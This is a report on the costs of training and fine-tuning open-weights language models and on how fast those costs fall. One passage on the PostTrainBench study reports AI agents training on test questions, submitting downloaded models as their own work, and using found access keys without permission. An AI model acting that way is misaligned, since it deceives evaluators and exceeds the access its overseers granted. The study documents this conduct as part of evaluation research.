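Volunteer groups were once among the few sources of large open-weights models. EleutherAI formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. In 2021, two of its members, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on chips that Google lent through a free research programme. GPT-J was the best open-weights model of its type at the time. Repeating its training run of about 400 billion tokens would cost around $30,000 at late-2026 prices.

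EleutherAI followed it in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B. The cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model of its type that anyone could download, but it had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. The group never trained a model of GPT-3's size.

The company Hugging Face organised BigScience, a project involving more than a thousand researchers. In 2022 the project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French government provided 384 A100 GPUs on a public supercomputer for about three and a half months, under a grant worth an estimated €3 million. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week, and software faults sometimes stopped training for hours.

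BLOOM was arguably the best open-weights model in many of its languages, some of which had never had a model that large. EleutherAI and BigScience could lead in open-weights models partly because most companies kept their best weights private. From 2023, Meta and others released the weights of stronger models, and volunteers had less reason to spend months training their own.

Developers have since used public computers for larger jobs. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how developers adapted their software to pretrain a model of about 1 trillion parameters on shared European machines. Researchers can apply for time on such machines, but whoever allocates that time decides which projects go ahead.

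### Training over the internet

Volunteers could avoid that dependence by connecting their own computers, but home internet connections are far too slow for chips to exchange results after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection.

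Covenant AI trained a much larger model this way than anyone had before. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants with at least eight B200s each trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each group of machines held a complete copy of the model, and training went in rounds:

1. Each participant trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which took about 20 minutes.
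2. The software worked out how far each parameter had moved. It kept only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and rounded them to two bits each, which made the update about 146 times smaller.
3. It saved the changes it had left out and added most of their value to the next round, so that small but consistent changes were not lost.
4. Participants uploaded their updates to online storage. Everyone then downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and began the next round from the same model.

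Sharing the updates took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent almost 95% of the time training. The connections were probably faster than the upload limit of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give, because each update is about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed.

Anyone with the hardware could join, so the organisers also had to guard against faulty or dishonest work. A program called Gauntlet applied each update to the model and measured whether the loss fell. It penalised updates that lowered the loss more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, since this could mean the participant had copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them, so about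 30% of the updates went unused.

Participation was lower than the organisers had planned, so they extended the training schedule partway through to reach the intended number of tokens. Later the loss stopped falling, and they got it to fall again by scaling down the combined updates.

Few hobbyists could have joined the project, which Lidin and colleagues describe as democratising. The eight B200s needed by one participant rent for about $76 an hour at the late-November price, so an entire $100,000 budget would cover them for 55 days. The length of the rounds implies that the useful work took about 260,000 B200-hours, which would cost $2.5 million. Including the unused updates would bring the total to about $3.6 million.

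Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023, was trained on nearly twice as many tokens and scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Covenant-72B was not state of the art in any of the four senses, although it set a record for the size of a training run over the internet. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024 but that it was old-fashioned by 2026. Its training run used only about 160 chips at a time, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

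The technique could probably handle larger models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in training runs over the internet had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but was still about 1,000 times smaller. At those rates, internet training runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, at its peak had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days. Training over the internet also uses chips less effectively. With one common method, spreading the work over eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the computing by a third.

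Participants can share the computing without sharing control of the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that Covenant AI later left Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". The company alleged that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, still had authority over the network.

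### Non-profits and small companies with millions to spend

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has disclosed more about the cost of an open model than most organisations. The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 covers 56 days of training. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, which added about $226,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

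Even an experienced team loses time to faults. Ettinger and colleagues report that an unreliable cluster stretched one stage of post-training over several days and that they lost at least another day during reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, writes in *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, that the team had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025. It came out that November, but the delay gave the team time to train a larger model.

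Other open projects have had more expensive problems. Marin, which publishes its experiments as it goes, had to change its 32-billion-parameter model during training because the loss became unstable. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes restarting the training of a 3-billion-parameter model after 1 trillion tokens. That much training costs about $37,000 for a model of this size, so an individual who had to restart at that point would lose more than a third of the largest budget considered here.

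The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, and the $2.75 million does not include their pay. Ai2 also has far more institutional backing than an individual has. Its *NSF OMAI* page announces a combined $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open models and the infrastructure behind them.

Olmo 3.1 Think was arguably the best fully open model when it came out, and the case is stronger among models of its size. It led the other fully open models on most of the mathematics and coding tests, but K2-V2, a fully open model with more than twice as many parameters, scored higher on MMLU and on difficult science questions. Ai2 has since turned to larger designs and in October 2026 released software for training mixture-of-experts models.

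Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. The run took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and used 17 trillion tokens, about 8 trillion of them synthetic. Arcee put the total cost at $20 million, including salaries, data and the smaller models in the same family. This total is a more realistic guide to what a new developer would spend than the cost of the final training run alone, and it is 200 times the upper limit of an individual budget.

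When Arcee released a preview of Trinity Large in January 2026, the model was one of the strongest open-weights models from an American company, but Chinese developers had better open-weights models.

A company with better methods might need much less computing. Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weights model, with about $500,000 of computing. Magic then spent about $4 million on a larger run, and the resulting model beat every public base model at predicting text. That result does not show how good an assistant the model would make after post-training. The company says its savings built up over a long time, and the price of the runs excludes that research. The smaller run costs only five times the largest individual budget, so one person might be able to afford something similar in a few years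 if Magic's methods became public.

### The models on the same test

MMLU is the only test with scores for most of these models. The scores are only roughly comparable because the developers asked the questions in different ways. The last two rows are open-weights models from large companies.

| Model | Developer | Computing cost | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | small company | about $1,500 | 60.7% |
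| Covenant-72B | at least 70 participants | about $2.5 million (est.) | 67.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | non-profit | about $3 million | 86.4% |
| Trinity Large, preview | small company | part of a $20 million project | 87.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about $6 million (est.) | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | Alibaba | not published | 90.1% |

The estimate for gpt-oss is based on the 2.1 million H100-hours listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Covenant-72B cost more than a thousand times as much as HRM-Text but scored only about six points higher. HRM-Text was trained partly on answers from stronger models, and Covenant-72B mostly on ordinary web pages. The choice of training text can evidently matter more than a large difference in spending, at least on a multiple-choice test.

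The small gap at the top of the table is misleading because some MMLU questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, which makes good models bunch together around 90%. Developers therefore now pay more attention to harder tests, such as the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, and the Trinity Large preview, which had little training in long reasoning, scored about 24%. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0% for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about 1 trillion parameters that the company trained from scratch without distilling other developers' models.

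By late 2026, even AIME was too easy to rank the leading models. The Artificial Analysis index instead uses office work and difficult coding tasks, and the best open-weights models scored well below Claude Fable 5.2 on it. A model like HRM-Text, which can barely write code and was not trained for conversation, could not do most of those tasks.

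## Case reports: improving a model that someone else trained

A person who downloads a pretrained model avoids the most expensive stage of training and can spend the whole budget on improving the model. In 2025, several groups did this for $20 to $8,000, and some of their models matched much larger ones at competition mathematics. All the groups described here started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had cost far more to pretrain.

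### Ways to change a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. With the Adam optimiser, it takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip must store running averages of past adjustments as well as the parameter itself. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 50 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. A model with 32 billion needs more than 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven H100s.

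Low-rank adapters, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, need much less. The original weights stay frozen. Beside a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the developer adds two thin matrices, one with *d* rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, and the model adds the two together. Training changes only the thin matrices:

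parameters in one adapter = r × (d + k)

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) used adapters with *r* = 16 on Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3.1 billion parameters. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix in that model has about 4.2 million parameters, while its adapter has 16 × (2,048 + 2,048), or 65,536. Adapters on every matrix in the model's 36 layers would have about 30 million parameters, or 1% of the total. The frozen weights were stored at 4 bits each and took up less than 2 gigabytes, so the training could run on a gaming card.

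Adapters have limited capacity. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found in 2025 that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small or medium datasets, but fell behind when the dataset was large for the adapter's size.

Distillation from a stronger model can use either method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but many open-weights licences allow it.

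In a common version of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes a group of answers to each one. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

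Writing so many attempts takes a lot of computation. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, used 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for the version that answers directly.

### Low-cost projects from 2025

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length before it answers. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write its reasoning and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and any questions that smaller or similar Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

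Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at late-2026 prices. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then had the program replace the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. The model kept reasoning, sometimes found a mistake, and reached 56.7%. This was a gain of only two problems, but the score was well above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview.

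Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers were correct, so the model probably learned how to work through problems more than it learned particular facts. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways, including at random, scored about 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought little gain over the selected 1,000. The $20 does not cover these comparisons, and one run on the full set would take around 400 H100-hours, or $1,200.

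Three weeks earlier, the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley had released Sky-T1. The group trained the same Qwen model on 17,000 examples written by QwQ, Alibaba's own reasoning model. The run took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, lower than s1, even though it was trained on 17 times as many examples. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, Sky-T1 scored 82.4%, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured 84.0% for the original Qwen model. Different teams ran the two tests, but any improvement on MATH500 was small.

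For TinyZero, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, without using answers from a stronger model. The task was a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model guessed at first, then learned to try combinations, check them and start again. A model with 0.5 billion parameters never got past guessing. The experiment cost less than $30. Skill at one number game has little practical use, but TinyZero let anyone with a rented GPU study a method that had seemed to need a large laboratory.

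VibeThinker-1.5B was the most ambitious of these projects. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes how ten researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. During fine-tuning, they saved copies of the model and tested which ones could find a correct solution within several tries. They chose the best copy for each area, such as algebra or geometry, and averaged the weights of the chosen copies. They then used reinforcement learning, concentrating on problems the model solved about half the time.

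The training took 3,900 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. It raised VibeThinker's score on AIME 2025 from 4.3% to 74.4%, above the 70.0% scored by the original DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model more than 400 times as large. But on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker scored 46.7%, well below R1's 71.5%.

### The cost already in the base model

The low price reported for DeepSeek-R1 also covers only the last part of the work. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. About 101,000 hours went into R1-Zero, a trial version trained by reinforcement learning alone, 41,000 into R1 itself and 5,000 into creating training examples.

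R1 started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had cost $5.6 million to train. Training R1 from that base cost another $294,000, or 5% of the combined total of about $5.9 million, excluding research and salaries. That is still almost three times the largest individual budget, and DeepSeek ran the R1 training on 512 chips at a time.

The same calculation works for the other projects. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and the mathematics version on about a trillion more. The Qwen estimates below use the same price and utilisation as the earlier budget table.

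| Project | Added computing cost | Cost of pretraining the base model | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | about $20 (est.) | $7 million (est.) | 26.7% → 56.7% |
| Sky-T1 | $450 | $7 million (est.) | 26.7% → 43.3% |
| TinyZero | under $30 | $700,000 (est.) | not tested |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | $7,800 | $350,000 (est.) | 6.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | $5.6 million | 15.6% → 79.8% |

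Because the weights are free, someone deciding how to spend $10,000 needs to consider only the added cost. The larger figure is relevant to whether an individual could have produced the model without Alibaba. Even VibeThinker's tiny base model would have cost more than three times the largest individual budget.

### Small teams in 2026

In June 2026, the Weibo group released a larger model, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The group started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, another of Alibaba's older models, and fine-tuned it on solutions written by stronger models, with several for each problem. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science in turn. Finally, they trained the model on its own best solutions and on following instructions.

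VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. The team also tested it on programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, too recent for the problems to have been in the base model's training text. Its first submission was correct in 123 of 128 attempts, about the same as GPT-5.2 with 122 and Gemini 3 Flash with 124.

On GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76.2% for Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-4B. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning fits into few parameters but knowledge of the world needs many. Their results are consistent with that idea, though Qwen's lead might also come partly from a newer base model with better training text.

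The same month, DeepReinforce, a little-known developer, released Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models built on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The developer reported the best coding results among open models of similar size. The programmer Willison (2026) ran the 35-billion-parameter version from a 20-gigabyte file and found that it handled long series of tool calls well. One user's good impression is weaker evidence than a contest with fresh problems, but it concerns work that people want done.

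Small teams built both models from free weights, and an individual with enough patience and skill could use the same methods.

### How much of the work AI agents can do

An individual may no longer need all of that skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and one H100 for ten hours. The agents had to find data, write the training code and submit an improved model. The study used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, writing and health advice.

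In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve the coding of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's fees were $4.62, and GPU time costs up to another $30 per attempt.

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% with a system that draws on more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. By this measure, the share of the gap that agents closed rose from about a third to nearly three quarters in eight months.

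That probably overstates what the agents can do. Untrained models score badly partly because they ignore the required answer format, and showing them a few examples raises their average to 18.1%. The agents also trained a separate model for each test, while the developers had to make one model for all tasks. This specialisation helped most with function calling, where *TrainExplorer* averaged 92% and the developers' versions 85%. On AIME 2025, *TrainExplorer* scored only 11%, compared with 29% for the developers' versions.

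*TrainExplorer* used GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, as its agent, so this work doesn't require a closed model. But someone has to check the results, because Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting finished models they had downloaded, and using, without permission, access keys they had found. In March, Clark expected that within two years agents would be able to find an open-weights model and improve it for a given purpose by themselves.

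### Whether this training adds ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of facts, coding and problem solving showed little or no improvement outside the tasks the examples covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style, and the raters had not noticed the mistakes. The team concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

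s1 and VibeThinker avoid part of this objection because a program marks their answers, and a confident style earns no points on AIME. Their training examples also contained the full reasoning, while ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly did not. But the remaining weakness in science is much what Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted.

A related objection is that reinforcement learning appears to make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with a few hundred attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. *Reasoning Path Divergence* shows how much one attempt can understate a model's ability. Before further training, its Qwen2.5-3B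 solved 4.2% of AIME 2024 problems on the first try and 16.7% within 16 tries.

Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for other model families. Some researchers suspected that Qwen's training text had contained the test questions. All four low-cost projects started from Qwen2.5, so their methods might produce smaller gains on another base model.

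Xu and colleagues reply that Alibaba released VibeThinker's base model in September 2024, months before the AIME 2025 problems existed. That rules out a leak in the base model, but not in the later training data, where they relied on a filter that removes matching runs of ten words. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) offered a stronger reply to Yue by running reinforcement learning for much longer on more varied tasks. The resulting model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had.

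The most likely explanation is that short reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while long training and distillation can add some new ability. Reliability matters a lot to a person with a practical task, since few users will sort through hundreds of answers to find the correct one. But a base model that lacks the necessary knowledge will still limit the result.

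### Who releases weights, and how far behind they are

Most of the strongest open weights in 2026 come from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. Its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weights model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, among the key releases. In Europe, Mistral published the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

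American companies also release the weights of strong models. The investor Tunguz mentions Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that Thinking Machines released in July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change a model and sell the result. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have the same licence, but earlier versions of Gemma came with extra conditions.

A permissive licence does not require a developer to disclose how a model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People can improve these models but could not rebuild them, even with enough money.

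Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weights models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, counting from when a closed model first reached the same level on an index of many tests. The lag varies by ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. FutureSearch reports that US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind on their own tests. Developers may tune their models for well-known public tests, so the longer estimates deserve some weight.

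A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable than the leader. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier. The leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### If the releases stop

Companies that release open weights can stop. Alibaba has released many open-weight models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus for paying users of its service, and Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as closed too. Governments could also restrict open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that publicly endorsed open weights that July (Combs, 2026).

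If releases stopped, people could still use the existing models, because the Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms and thousands of copies already exist. VibeThinker-3B got near-frontier mathematics scores in 2026 with a base model from 2024, so independent work on reasoning could continue for some time.

Work that depends on up-to-date knowledge or broad ability would suffer sooner. After a year without releases, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months, or less if outsiders improved the existing models. Non-profits such as Ai2 could supply new base models, but they have millions of dollars to spend, while the companies have hundreds of millions. An individual could not replace even the smaller Qwen models.

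### The records within reach

Improving someone else's model does not produce the best model overall. The starting weights are already months behind the best models, and these projects improved their models mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

Improving the best open-weights model, Kimi K3, is affordable but difficult. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so training adapters for it would require at least three machines with eight H100s each, which together cost about $1,700 a day. A person could pay for several weeks of that. But Moonshot has already done extensive post-training, so an outsider would be more likely to improve one skill than the whole model.

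Building the best model of a given size is a more realistic goal. VibeThinker-3B was arguably the best model of about 3 billion parameters at mathematics, though not at science. Setting a record on a single task is easier still if few others are competing. An agent in PostTrainBench used one GPU for at most ten hours to train a small Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Larger models may do better on the same test, but a person who needs a small, private model for one job can now make a better one than the original developer offers.

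## Measurements of how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper

Matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy matched it for $73 in 2026. But the state of the art keeps rising. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one ability score. The best model's score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

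A person with a fixed budget can therefore build a better model each year and still fall further behind. How far behind they end up depends on how quickly costs fall. Estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, partly because some measure the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one.

### The falling price of GPT-2

The drop from $43,000 to $73 took seven years, so the yearly rate is the seventh root of the whole fall:

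(43,000 ÷ 73)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

By March 2026, nanochat's contributors had lowered the price to $40, which means it had fallen by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Cheaper computing and more efficient training contributed about equally, each improving by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year, although the figure for training efficiency depends on an estimate of how much arithmetic was needed to train GPT-2.

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown at a similar pace since 2023, by 49% a year. But it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

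### An estimate for frontier models

GPT-2 is a very low target by current standards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress up to the level of GPT-5. No single test suits both old and new models, because early models all fail the hardest tests and good models all score about the same on the easiest. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to fit the scores as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

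Ho and colleagues then related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute in FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the amount of ability that a developer gains by using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data for every size, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

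e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

The sixfold rate and the 1.6 from the GPT-2 comparison are both based only on the amount of arithmetic, so chip prices do not explain the difference. The rates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' benchmarks include mathematics and coding, at which models improved quickly once developers began using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training would do little for a model as weak as GPT-2. The periods also differ, since the GPT-2 comparison starts in 2019 and many of the models that determined the rate in Ho and colleagues' data came out after 2023.

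Some of the sixfold gain may also come from uncounted compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which get some of their ability from compute used on another model. But the totals for the remaining models can omit similar compute, such as that used to generate training text.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, because they had too little data to test it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models with and without methods introduced between 2012 and 2023.

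Most methods saved about the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. The main exception was switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. As compute increases, a Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's, so the switch saves proportionally more in larger runs. Better ways of dividing compute between parameters and tokens, such as the Chinchilla ratio, also save more in large runs.

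The improvements of those 11 years amount to a gain of about 155-fold, or 1.6 times a year, for a run of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can finish in less than an hour. At the scale of the largest models, the gain is nearly 7,000-fold, or 2.2 times a year.

Gundlach later estimated a rate of 1.61 for 2019 to 2026 from the NanoGPT speedrun records. The close match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, the speedrun figures imply a 6.8-fold gain and the MIT experiments only 2.9-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun methods work only on the contest's small model and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

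The speedrun rate also leaves out gains from better training text. Gundlach's rough adjustment for better text and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2.

These results are mostly discouraging for someone with little compute. Methods for small runs seem to improve about twofold a year rather than sixfold. Someone might also reject a good method because its advantage grows with size, so it can look useless in a $10 experiment. But most published methods help small models, so copying them is still worthwhile.

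### Checking a forecast from 2024

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, forecast in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year.

It is too early to check the full five years, but comparing two models on MMLU gives some idea. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B got the same score in late 2025. Renting chips for GPT-4's final run would have cost about $80 million, if the usual twofold difference between rental and hardware estimates applies. Olmo's cost about $3 million. That is a 27-fold fall in 2.75 years, or a factor of about 3.3 per year.

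The other comparison covers six years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and HRM-Text scored 60.7% in 2026 after a training run that cost $1,472. Renting chips for GPT-3's final training run would have cost at least $2 million, calculated by the same method. The price therefore fell at least 1,300-fold, again by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

At that rate, the cost takes nearly six years to fall a thousandfold, so CNAS was only slightly too optimistic by this measure. Both comparisons are imperfect. HRM-Text learned partly from the answers of much larger models, which makes its training look cheaper than it was. Olmo is far better than GPT-4 at competition mathematics, so matching GPT-4 in that subject would have cost less than $3 million.

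### How long until $10,000 is enough

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $175 million at $2.50 per H100-hour. If the cost of matching the resulting model falls by a constant factor every year, the wait until someone can afford it is

years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The cost must fall 17,500-fold to fit a budget of $10,000. At the GPT-2 rate, a 2.5-fold fall each year, that would take 10.7 years (ln 17,500 / ln 2.5 = 9.77 / 0.916). Multiplying Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain by 1.49 for better chips gives a fall of about ninefold a year, which shortens the wait to 4.4 years.

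| Yearly fall in cost | Basis for the rate | Years until $100,000 | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | speedrun methods, with no cheaper chips | 15.9 | 20.8 |
| 2.5-fold | GPT-2 comparison | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| 3.3-fold | MMLU comparisons | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues' rate, with cheaper chips | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The starting price has little effect on the estimate. At $2.95 per H100-hour, the same run costs $207 million, which adds about two months at the GPT-2 rate and less at the ninefold rate. The yearly factor matters far more. The estimate depends on that factor staying constant for years, on companies publishing their methods or outsiders rediscovering them, and on the person getting the run right the first time.

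The cost probably won't keep falling by the same factor each year if some savings shrink with the size of the run, because each improvement would make the run smaller and the next might then save less. Suppose the cost falls ninefold a year for three years, to about $240,000, and then 2.5-fold a year. The wait for a $10,000 run would be 6.5 years, compared with 4.4 if the ninefold fall continued. If rental prices stayed flat, so that only the sixfold yearly gain from better methods counted, the wait would be 5.5 years. A wait of four to eleven years seems reasonable, and the MMLU comparisons suggest about eight.

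By then the frontier will have moved. If frontier training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will rise from $175 million to $46 billion in 4.4 years and to about $110 trillion in 10.7 years. The last figure is close to the yearly output of the world economy, so the growth has to slow well before then. Slower growth in spending would help individuals catch up, but only if methods and chips kept improving despite the slowdown. Much of that improvement comes from experiments paid for by the companies that train frontier models.

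Ho and colleagues' figures also imply that someone with a fixed budget would fall behind the best models. Those models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, about 0.30 of which came from better methods that an individual could also use if they became public. Cheaper chips would add *k* × ln(1.49), or about 0.07. The individual's models would therefore improve by about 0.37 units a year, 0.18 less than the best models. After three years, the gap would have grown by about as much as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

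Even with the Llama 3.1 figures, in which better methods account for the most progress, the individual would gain only about 0.45 units a year. Most of the remaining progress comes from larger training runs, which someone on a fixed budget cannot afford.

### The price of using a model

By most estimates, the price of using models has fallen faster than the cost of training them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He looked for the cheapest way to get a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

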